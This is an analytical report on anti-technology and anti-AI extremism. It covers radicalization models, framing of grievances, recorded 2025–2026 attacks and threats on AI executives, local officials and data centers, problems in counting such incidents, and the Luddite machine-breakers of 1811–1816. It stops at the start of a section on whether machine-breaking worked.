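# Radicalization Narratives About AI and the Risk of Anti-Technology Violence

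## What is anti-technology extremism?

Anti-technology extremism is the belief that people must use violence or sabotage to stop a technology or bring down technological society. It predates artificial intelligence (AI), which has recently become one of its main targets. Mere distrust of AI is far more common. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% felt more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their own area, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026).

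Hardly any of these people have attacked anyone. Some attacks have happened, including two in April 2026, on the homes of an AI company's chief executive and a city councilor in Indianapolis. The full number is unknown. Mauro Lubrano, a researcher at Bath, points out in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and that analysts have often filed them under other causes. But even if the true count were a hundred times the known one, it would be tiny next to the well over a hundred million American adults who are worried about AI. The base rate of such violence, meaning how common it is in the whole population before considering any warning signs, is very low. Distrust of AI therefore cannot by itself explain why a person becomes violent.

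Much of the hostility is directed at data centers, the buildings or campuses that house the computers used to train and run AI models, along with much of the rest of the internet. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to Department of Energy figures in the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. Many more people live near a data center, or soon will, than near the headquarters of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models. People near data centers get the noise and the strain on the grid and water supply, while much of the benefit goes elsewhere.

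### Opposition and extremism

Researchers define anti-technology extremism in slightly different ways. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) describes a loose ideological current whose followers see modern technology as a single connected system that threatens humanity's existence and believe violence against it is justified. Lubrano finds this current in three milieus. Insurrectionary anarchists favor immediate attacks by small independent cells over building mass organizations. Eco-extremists attack people and technology in the name of wild nature, often without hope of a better society. Eco-fascists combine the defense of nature with a belief in racial or national hierarchy.

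This description fits someone who wants to end industrial civilization better than someone who wants to stop only AI. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, uses a broader definition. It counts the destruction of a single technology as a possible goal, and it includes ideologies with other goals in which hostility to technology is a minor theme. The broader definition suits AI because a person can fear AI without objecting to other technologies. Some violence may fall outside even this definition. The Counter Extremism Project gives the example of a resident enraged by a local planning decision, who might attack a data center without having any view of technology.

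Criticism of technology is not extremism, even when it is furious or mistaken. For example, in May 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing and pressed an Environmental Protection Agency official about it. Georgia residents had said that the construction of a Meta data center was contaminating their water. Their complaint and her questions are criticism, whether or not the residents are right about the cause.

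Lawful opposition goes further and tries to stop the project. Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers from their city, and New York State has imposed a moratorium on the largest ones. The *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which counts protests and political violence, links the spread of data centers to a sharp rise in demonstrations. Grassroots groups now oppose data centers in 49 states, according to Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026*.

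Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence to make a point, usually while accepting the arrest that follows. Residents who sit down in front of a construction gate are a typical example. Other actions are harder to classify. In July 2026, activists from Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center, citing the undemocratic power of a few very rich people and the use of electricity. The group claimed the action openly, as people who practice civil disobedience do, but the Soufan Center lists it among signs of escalation. Sociologists call the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics than the rest its radical flank, though it may still be entirely non-violent.

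Property damage is extremism when it serves an extremist doctrine, even if nobody gets hurt. In November 2025, an insurrectionary anarchist cell set fire to a construction site, the first of the recent attacks that *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) examines. A resident who kicks over a developer's sign in anger may hold no doctrine at all, in which case the damage is not extremism.

Extremism in the sense used above depends on whether someone believes violence or sabotage is necessary, not on how radical their demands are. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement that wants to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and non-violent means. That aim is extremely radical, but the movement is not extremist in this sense. The same article treats Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the development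 of more powerful AI, as expressions of real public concern.

Officials who lose sight of that test can do harm. Scholars use the word "securitization" for treating a political dispute as a security threat, and Lubrano warns that securitizing hostility to technology amplifies the message of the most radical factions. Those factions have already given up on reform, believing that voting, courts, regulation and protest can no longer bring redress. When police open a file on a peaceful campaigner, they give anyone who argues this way something to cite as evidence.

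### Three meanings of "accelerationism"

People with opposite aims use the word "accelerationism", and writing on AI often confuses them. Militant accelerationism is the belief that violence should be used to hasten the collapse of the present order. Neo-Nazi groups made the idea notorious, and Lubrano finds a version of it across anti-technology extremism, where the aim is to bring down industrial civilization.

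Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose online movement of technologists and investors who want AI and other technologies to advance faster and with fewer restrictions. It is unrelated to militant accelerationism, whose followers might want to burn down the data centers that effective accelerationists want built quickly.

In philosophy, "accelerationism" refers to a body of writing on whether intensifying capitalism's tendencies, including technological change, is the way to move beyond it. Much of this writing responds to the British philosopher Nick Land's work of the 1990s. It has left-wing and right-wing versions, and most of it is theory that does not propose attacks.

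An anti-technology extremist does not have to be an accelerationist of any kind. Someone who attacks an AI company because they believe AI will destroy civilization is trying to prevent a collapse.

### From opinion to action

Fathali Moghaddam's influential 2005 model sought to explain why only a few members of a large aggrieved population turn to terrorism, comparing the process to climbing a staircase that narrows toward the top. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, summarize its six floors. On the ground floor people perceive injustice, or feel deprived compared with others. On the first floor they look for ways to put things right. On the second they grow angry at whoever they hold responsible, and on the third they accept a morality that justifies terrorism. On the fourth they join a terrorist group. On the fifth they come to see enemy civilians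 as less than human, and so as legitimate targets. In this model, everyone who reaches the top has passed through every floor in order.

Moghaddam's staircase model is intuitive, and it shows that closed channels would matter on the first floor, where people search for options. In the psychology thesis *Terrorisme*, Lygre (2009) checked the model against published research and found evidence for most of the theories that Moghaddam placed on the separate floors. But Lygre found no evidence for the transitions between floors, and little that tied the processes to terrorism in particular.

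Case histories also don't always follow the fixed order. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman described people who joined a militant group through relatives and friends and adopted its ideology afterwards. In 2010 Jamie Bartlett and colleagues compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups distrusted government and felt shut out of society to some degree, but the non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. The samples are small, but this result would be unlikely if protest were a lower step on the way to violence. A model whose fourth floor is joining a group also explains little about people who attack alone.

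McCauley and Moskalenko respond by separating radicalization of opinion, which means coming to approve of violence for a cause, from radicalization of action, which means moving to commit, plan or directly help with violence. They model each as a separate pyramid, with most people at the base.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Feel a personal moral duty to take up violence | Terrorists: illegal action that targets civilians |
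| Third | Justifiers: think violence for the cause justified | Radicals: illegal action for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizers: believe in the cause, do not justify violence | Activists: legal political action |
| Base | Neutral: do not care about the cause | Inert: do nothing for the cause |

People can skip levels on the way up or down, and a high place in one pyramid does not imply a high place in the other. Humam al-Balawi, who later carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan, posted jihadist messages for months but did not act on them until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, which gave him the opportunity. Other people with few or no radical ideas join in violence out of revenge, a wish for status, or love for a friend who is already involved.

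McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that roughly 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. McCauley and Moskalenko compare this group, about 50,000 adults in each country, with perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors. The ratio may be different for AI. The two-pyramids model also has other support. When they asked people what they would be willing to do for a cause, readiness for legal activism and readiness for illegal, violent action were distinct dimensions. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) still relies on this result. The result concerns intentions, which are easier to measure than actions.

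One weakness of the model is that its third level of action covers all illegal acts short of attacks on civilians, so the residents at the construction gate are in the same tier as the arsonists. Lone attackers are a more serious problem, as McCauley and Moskalenko concede. Some are isolated and troubled people, such as, in their view, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a bombing campaign against technological society from 1978 to 1995. Others are sociable and idealistic, and sympathize so strongly with victims of an injustice that they feel bound to act. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist whose threats closed clinics across the United States. In people like Waagner, opinion does seem to lead to action without the involvement of a group.

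### What a narrative does

Both models describe how people radicalize, but they explain less about the narratives people come to believe along the way. In the study of extremism, a narrative is an account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what must be done. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how movements build such accounts, and divides the process into diagnosis, remedy and call to act. All movements do this, including peaceful ones such as a local campaign against rezoning farmland for a data center.

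Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Opponents in the town may agree that the project will raise electricity bills and strain the water supply, but disagree about whether to blame the company, the utility, the council or AI itself. The nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s split bitterly over a similar question, with different groups blaming the defense industry, capitalism, runaway technology or moral decline. The choice of culprit narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. A new tariff would satisfy opponents who blame the way the utility shares out its costs, but not those who blame AI itself.

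Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. Opponents of the data center might ask the council to refuse the rezoning or to make the company pay for grid upgrades. Supporters also use framing when they describe a shrinking tax base as the problem, present the data center as the solution, and urge their neighbors to speak up for it, as they may do. Each side then has to answer the other's account.

Motivational framing gives people who already agree a reason to act. Benford found four kinds of reason among disarmament activists: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and acting is a duty. These reasons can conflict. Activists who emphasized the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat began to doubt that they could do anything about it, and they compensated with elaborate appeals to duty. In the town, activists might say that the council votes on Tuesday, that residents of the next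 county won a similar vote, and that everyone should come and speak.

A narrative that justifies violence has the same parts and may start from the same electricity bill. It shifts the blame from a decision to the people who made it, and portrays them as conspirators or killers. It describes the hearing as a sham, so the channels for objecting seem closed and ordinary remedies look naive. Its call to act stresses severity, urgency and duty, and presents violence as the only remaining option that could work. Comparing the two narratives shows where they differ, but it cannot show that anyone who heard the second one acted on it.

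Blame for harm involving AI is unusually hard to assign because model developers, corporate customers, public agencies and automated systems may all contribute to one decision. A person harmed by that decision may find nobody who seems responsible, a problem known as the accountability gap. The Counter Extremism Project observes that a data center, by contrast, has an address, and the council member who approved it lives nearby. Attackers may also turn to less protected targets when companies guard their executives and campuses, a shift that researchers call target substitution. People angry at a distant company can therefore direct that anger at a local official. In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a contested data center was under construction, announced her resignation and cited death threats.

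## What attacks and threats over AI have been recorded?

Most of the recorded hostility consists of threats like the ones in Saline Township. Physical attacks over AI are few enough to describe one by one, and none of those described here on company leaders, local officials or infrastructure killed anyone. In September 2025, RANE (2025), which sells risk analysis, still knew of only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks against AI infrastructure, though it expected AI to fuel extremism and violence in the coming years. Such forecasts are weak evidence because firms that sell security advice benefit from them, but the attacks did become more serious over the next twelve months.

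An attacker's motive is often harder to establish than their actions. The best evidence is a statement in which the attacker gives AI as the reason. An anonymous message at the scene is weaker evidence because its author may not be the attacker. The target alone proves very little, since people shoot at houses and damage electrical equipment for many reasons.

### Company leaders and staff

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices. Wired reported that the company had warned staff about a man associated with the protest group Stop AI who had expressed interest in physically harming them. He had announced that he was no longer part of the group, which campaigns without violence. Nobody attacked the offices that day, and the lockdown is evidence of little more than a threat that the company took seriously.

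Five months later, in the early morning of April 10, 2026, a firebomb started a small fire on a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

Federal prosecutors charged him three days later. They allege that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw the firebomb, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. He then allegedly went to the headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers say they found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document.

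That document is the main reason his alleged motive is better recorded than any other in the American cases. According to prosecutors, he used it to argue against AI, urge the killing of AI executives and their investors, list names and supposed addresses, and admit trying to kill Altman. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college on the same day. He also wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, from The Philadelphia Inquirer. Posts on a Substack account in his name had expressed the same fear, though the FBI said it still had work to do on that material.

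The federal charges are attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law classes some incendiary devices as firearms. San Francisco's district attorney brought separate state charges, including attempted murder. US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An attack meant only to kill one executive might not meet that test, even if the attacker was motivated by hatred of AI.

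At the first state hearing, on April 14, public defender Diamond Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had no previous arrests. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins answered that the evidence showed intent to murder. The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

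Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. After a hearing on July 8, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, which is court-ordered treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking it for the time being. The court set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

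The prosecution and the defense may both be right about the defendant. Psychosis could help explain why he allegedly attacked when so many people with the same fear do not, and the document could explain why he chose Altman. The evidence that his grievance concerned AI is strong, but so far only the lawyers have said how much it contributed to the attack.

Gunfire near Altman's home two days later was a separate incident, since Moreno-Gama was already in custody. It counts as an attack over AI only if investigators can say who fired and why.

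Other companies have received threats too. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on threats to Anthropic staff in an article headlined *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. Such threats usually become public only when a company, its employees or the police disclose them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rise in reports comes from more threats or more disclosure.

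Executives and researchers were targets long before the current AI boom. Analysts at GNET (2026) point out that earlier attacks got less attention because the victims were less famous and few of the attacks were lethal. The firebombing of Altman's home may therefore seem like a bigger break with the past than it was.

### Local officials

Early on April 6, 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a City-County Council member who had recently backed a data center in his district. Gibson and his son were unharmed. A note under the doormat read "No data centers". Until then the opposition had been lawful. Fortune (2026) describes community leaders and clergy speaking against the project at a public hearing before the vote, many of them worried about pollution.

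The note makes a link to the data center likely, but Abrams (2026) acknowledges in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that it was the only immediate sign of a motive. Abrams nonetheless writes that the gunman was a man and that only one of Gibson's constituents turned to violence. Both details go beyond the public evidence, since police had named no suspect and given no motive a week after the shooting. Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*, a weak source, reports that there had still been no arrest by late May.

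Gibson's case is unusual because someone fired a gun. Officials elsewhere have mostly faced hostile messages. In Saline Township, the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, broke down as she resigned at the end of a two-hour meeting on May 13. 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats* reports that she spoke of threats to tar and feather her. The Miami Herald also mentions a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease. That wish is vicious but includes no promise to act, so anyone counting threats has to decide whether to include it.

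Officials who vote against data centers can still be threatened. On August 3, the council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, as opponents across the country have been demanding. On August 12, police contacted the mayor about a death threat tied to a data center project, which they considered credible. As of late August, police had not identified a suspect or established whether the sender supported or opposed data centers, according to *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, from Tom's Hardware. The Marshall threat should therefore not automatically be counted as an attack by an opponent of AI.

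In the same week, Salix, Iowa, a town of about 300 people, postponed a council meeting after Facebook posts put its government "in the crosshairs". Mayor Kevin Nelson said in Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa community postpones city council meeting after threats* (2026) that the posts called for death and "terroristic type things" against the whole city government. The county sheriff opened an investigation. Nelson traced the first threats to May, a month after the town annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site Google was evaluating. The council met on August 20, with police in the room, and voted 3 to 2 against a moratorium. In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who had approved a data center said police were stationed outside his house.

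The best counts of these threats come from the Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan research group at Princeton University. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by mid-April 2026 the group had found at least six cases in the past year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. The group recorded 550 incidents of threats and harassment against local officials on any issue in 2025. The periods differ, but if the two figures are comparable, AI accounted for about 1% of the total.

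The true share could be higher. The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) lists 15 events for March 2026, and in most of them the motive was unknown or did not fit a category. Some of those might concern data centers. The count of six also predates the threats in Saline Township, Marshall and Salix.

Threats against local officials were common before data centers became a national controversy. Hiller (2026), who presented the Princeton group's work to mayors, describes hostility as persistently high since 2022. The evidence includes more than 6,500 responses to surveys of local officials, over 275 interviews and a dataset of more than 2,000 incidents. Some of the people who now threaten officials over data centers might have threatened them over another issue in another year, but a threat can drive an official from office regardless of the sender's motive.

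### Data centers, power supplies and laboratories

On June 21, 2026, an explosion and fire damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony counts: arson, first-degree burglary, criminal damage and two counts of misconduct involving weapons. Prosecutors allege that he entered the site unlawfully with an explosive device. The damage came to nearly $148,000. The accused suffered burns and called 911. In late November he was in custody on a $1 million bond, with a trial set for March 10, 2027.

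None of those charges requires prosecutors to prove a grievance about AI, and Rossmann reports no motive. The data center is the only visible connection to AI. Americans have attacked or plotted against substations for different reasons. In 2022 two men in Washington State cut the power to burgle a business, and neo-Nazis later plotted against Baltimore's grid, hoping to cause social collapse. A trial may reveal why the Mesa defendant allegedly entered the site. Until then, the case should be listed as an attack that affected AI infrastructure, without classifying it as motivated by AI.

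European attackers have been more willing to explain themselves. In November 2025, a cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, near Paris. According to Lubrano's summary of their statement, the attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, asserting that it worked with the military companies behind AI-driven surveillance and weapons used in Gaza and at borders. They objected to particular uses of AI and to the people who profit from them. Someone who feared human extinction from AI might attack the same building for different reasons.

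On April 7, 2026, attackers used incendiary devices at a technology center under construction in Pisa, Italy, and at electrical facilities in central France that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war. In January, the German network Vulkangruppe had cited AI's demand for electricity, along with the fossil fuel industry, as a reason for sabotage that cut power to 45,000 Berlin homes. Such claims can be unreliable, because anyone can publish one and a small group has reasons to make itself look important. But where police have not identified anyone, a detailed claim is often the best available evidence of motive.

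Lubrano sees little sign of a coordinated international campaign in these events. Most of the attackers chose similar targets but acted alone or in small, separate cells, so it is hard to infer one attacker's beliefs from another's. The arsonists in Meudon and the person who shot at Gibson's home may have nothing in common except that both chose targets connected with data centers.

In September 2026 vandals damaged two buildings in Montreal, one belonging to Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and the other to an AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes smashed windows and graffiti, including a call to burn data centers. The word "ransack" suggests something worse than the damage described. Police thought about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions. The graffiti makes hostility to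 AI a likely motive, but investigators can learn little from it about whether the group had a wider doctrine.

Online threats also concentrate on infrastructure. Between July 2025 and July 2026, The Soufan Center collected posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit, and found hundreds that contained threatening language, a small fraction of all the hostile posts. Direct threats of violence were mostly against buildings and equipment. In many other posts, users wrote about burning "a data center" without naming one, or added an animated guillotine to a company's announcement. Some users misspelled words or used emojis to get past content moderation. The collection has a gap in its coverage of Facebook, where the threats in Salix appeared.

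The Soufan Center (2026) found some of the most threatening language in disputes over local decisions. Online threats can't simply be added to the count of physical attacks, because hostile posts are not the same as planning, as the Counter Extremism Project cautions, and few of the posts the Soufan Center collected seemed credible. A sudden rise in such posts might give police a reason to look more closely at a dispute, but it wouldn't show how many people were preparing an attack.

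The main cases differ considerably in how well the public evidence supports an AI motive.

| Case | Target | Evidence of an AI motive | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | Company staff | Limited: a company warning about one man | Threat only; no attack that day |
| Altman firebombing, April 2026 | Company leader and headquarters | Strong: alleged statements and a document | Not-guilty plea; preliminary hearing set for August 19 |
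| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 2026 | Unclear | Not established | Separate from the Moreno-Gama case |
| Gibson shooting, April 2026 | Local official | Moderate: an anonymous note | No arrest by late May |
| Marshall death threat, August 2026 | Local officials | Unclear: the sender's side is unknown | No suspect by late August |
| Mesa explosion, June 2026 | Substation supplying a data center | None reported | Trial set for March 10, 2027 |
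| Meudon arson, November 2025 | AI campus under construction | Strong, but mixed with opposition to war and surveillance | Anarchist cell claimed responsibility |
| Montreal vandalism, September 2026 | AI institute and company | Moderate: graffiti | One woman questioned and released |

### Which incidents count?

The number of recorded attacks and threats depends heavily on what researchers count, and two careful groups could study the same year and list almost none of the same cases. In *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), Byman and McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, count plots as well as completed attacks. They define terrorism as premeditated violence by nonstate actors for political goals, so a threatening Facebook post would normally not count. The Princeton researchers do count threats,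 but only against local officials, so their count excludes the attack on Altman's home.

The CSIS definition also excludes governments. A military drone strike on a data center in wartime could do more damage than all the attacks in the table, but the drone's operators might care only about the enemy's communications. Such a strike belongs in a study of how well data centers withstand attack, not in one of whether stories about AI turn people violent.

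The requirement of a political goal also excludes some violence over private grievances. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organization that studies extremism, separates personal grievances from ideological ones and puts seven incidents, or 9% of its 2025 total, in the personal category. A resident who fires at a councilor's house because a data center will spoil the view might belong there. If the same resident wanted to frighten every council in the state into refusing data centers, the shooting would be political. The physical evidence would look the same in both cases, and an anonymous three-word note may not be enough to establish the motive.

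The fire at a Kimberly-Clark warehouse had a target with no obvious connection to AI, since the company makes paper products such as tissues. An analyst could still count it as an attack on a large company, but counting it as an attack over AI would require evidence that the grievance was automation or AI. Anger about wages or working conditions would not be enough.

Other cases are hard to classify because the attackers care about AI but their targets have little to do with it. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* places the Zizians, a small group that emerged from online communities preoccupied with rationality and the dangers of AI, among the groups behind recent concern about anti-technology extremism. Prosecutors have charged several people associated with the Zizians over violent deaths, but the dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, neither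 of whom worked on AI. The Zizians might count if attackers only need to hold strong beliefs about AI, but if AI must be the reason for the violence, someone would have to show how it led to killings such as the landlord's.

Sometimes an attacker's grievance about AI is real but minor. According to AlterNet, the attackers of a San Diego mosque cited "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated content. Calling the attack anti-AI violence would hide the most important fact about it, which is that they targeted a mosque.

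A disrupted plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June 2026 shows how a weak connection to AI can grow as people retell a case. Abrams describes an affidavit alleging that one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose several concerns included data centers' use of water. The Soufan Center lists that concern among a range of grievances that motivated the plotters themselves. An analyst might count the plot as partly about AI after reading the Soufan Center's summary but leave it out after reading Abrams's.

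Even when people set fire to a data center, it can be unclear whether the attack was over AI. During protests in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators burned a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it was not an AI data center, and links the protests to corruption, unemployment and inequality. A search of news reports for "data center" and "arson" would still return this incident.

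Another mistake is to count arrests as attacks. Wilkins mentions scores of arrests in the United States of people who protested or defied local leaders at meetings about data centers. Many of them may have done nothing worse than refuse to stop speaking. Including those arrests would raise the total steeply, and most of the increase would reflect how strictly officials run their meetings.

Between one and seven of the attacks described above count as attacks over AI, depending on the rule used. If AI must be the main reason, in the attacker's own alleged words, only the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters counts. Including attackers who named AI as one reason among several adds Meudon and Berlin, bringing the total to three. Accepting anonymous messages at the scene as evidence adds Indianapolis and Montreal (five), and requiring no evidence of motive adds Mesa and the gunfire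 near Altman's home (seven). A wider category of attacks on technology would also include Pisa and central France.

With numbers this small, one doubtful case can create or erase a trend. In *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, Jensen and Cooter (2025) raised the same problem with the CSIS study of left-wing terrorism, objecting that its warning of historically high levels rested on just five plots and attacks over nearly seven months. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) comes with a methodology and a codebook, so outsiders can examine how CSIS classifies incidents more generally.

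In October 2026, CSIS published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examines the record of anti-AI violence alongside the history of how and why new terrorist causes emerge. The history is useful because a handful of attacks in one year can't show whether a lasting cause is forming. That depends partly on whether new attackers keep appearing after the first cases leave the news.

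Existing databases may also list anti-technology attacks under other causes, and Lubrano wants researchers to recode them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, classed 36% of the terrorist attacks in its 2025 figures, including failed and foiled ones, as left-wing or anarchist. Nobody has established how many of those attackers were mainly hostile to technology, let alone to AI. Recoding could substantially raise the count of anti-technology attacks.

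## What did the Luddites do, and did it work?

Commentators often compare opponents of AI with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites claimed to follow "General Ludd", a mythical leader named after an apprentice who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in a temper decades earlier. Most Luddites used machines in their own work, and the stocking frame, which they broke first, was more than 200 years old, although "Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes new technology.

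### The campaign of 1811 to 1816

Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire made stockings on hand-operated frames, which many rented from merchants called hosiers. Croppers in Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy shears, a skilled job that new shearing frames threatened to eliminate. Handloom weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire faced competition from power looms.

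Many of these workers had already tried lawful methods. In 1809 Parliament repealed a law that had stopped woollen manufacturers from hiring people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. Workers petitioned Parliament for protection but got little, even though one petition supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. Soldiers confronted mass meetings of weavers in Manchester and shot two people dead, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Then trade slumped, employers cut wages and food prices rose.

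The knitters began in early 1811 by entering workshops in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, removing parts from the frames and leaving them in churches as hostages. They wanted fair rates, wages in cash instead of goods, and no workers who hadn't served an apprenticeship. They also wanted hosiers to stop using larger frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide cloth. When the owners refused, knitters destroyed about 60 frames in one night. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks but resolved to restore the old rates, and the district was mostly quiet until the autumn.

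Threatening letters preceded the next wave. The writers typically accused a particular employer of a particular practice and warned of what would follow if it continued. They also appealed to religion, custom and community, much as protesters had in their letters for fifty years. In November, knitters attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One of them was shot dead, but the rest got in and destroyed the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone. Knitters later also broke some standard frames on which hosiers paid reduced wages or employed women, whose labor was cheaper. Lubrano puts the total at nearly 1,000 frames in the first three months.

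In Yorkshire the croppers' campaign became deadlier. They began breaking shearing frames around Huddersfield in February 1812, then moved on to Leeds. Within a fortnight they had destroyed most of the frames there that were not in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. In April they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, but soldiers were waiting and two Luddites died. The croppers then resolved to kill the owners of large mills. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but attackers killed another owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market. This looks like an early case of target substitution, since the attackers turned to owners after failing at a guarded mill. Griffin says they were also motivated by anger at the Luddites' deaths.

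The government had already passed the Frame Breaking Act in March 1812, which raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from fourteen years' transportation to death. Hobsbawm (1952) writes in *The machine breakers* that it deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Spain and Portugal in 1808. Officials and hosiers in Nottingham raised £2,000 for rewards, yet Hobsbawm writes that nobody in the county denounced a Luddite. The authorities did find suspects in Yorkshire, and in January 1813 they hanged 17 men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Isolated attacks continued until 1816.

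### Bargaining, politics or hatred of machines?

Historians long treated machine-breaking as a blind reaction to misery. Hobsbawm quotes a book from as late as 1950 that called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied". He replied that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so they could not easily stop production by refusing to work. Breaking the frames stopped production and kept other people from taking their places. On this view, the machine was the employer's most exposed property. In 1802, Wiltshire cloth workers fighting their employers burned hayricks and cut down trees as well as attacking mills.

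Hobsbawm accepted that some workers hated particular machines, but thought even they usually had a precise objection. In 1778–80, for example, rioters in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Hobsbawm may have overstated his case when he wrote that the East Midlands movement was not directed against new machinery at all, because Griffin describes the spread of new wide frames as one cause of the attacks that autumn.

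Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He thought their hostility to the new industry might have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy, but that their hopes made sense given what they had lived through. In his account, Luddism arose as the state was abandoning laws that had protected workers and imposing free markets against their will. Most working men could not vote, and unions were illegal. Thompson therefore saw the movement as political, not just a dispute over wages. The historian Malcolm Thomis argued that Thompson relied too much on oral tradition and made political thinkers out of the bemused victims of a slump.

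These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hobsbawm's explains why workers broke machines during disputes, and Thompson's helps explain why so many disputes escalated in 1811 and 1812. The evidence for a wider political aim is stronger for the north than for Nottinghamshire, since some northern Luddites took secret oaths and drilled with weapons. Both accounts leave little support for the older picture of a mob that simply hated machines, and such a mob would have had little reason to leave half of a hosier's frames intact.

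The croppers fit the definition of anti-technology extremism used above more closely than the knitters do. The croppers used sabotage, and eventually murder, to stop a particular machine. Most knitters wanted hosiers to pay the old rates and stop abusing a machine that the knitters depended on. Neither group wanted to abolish technology as a whole.

### Did machine-breaking work?

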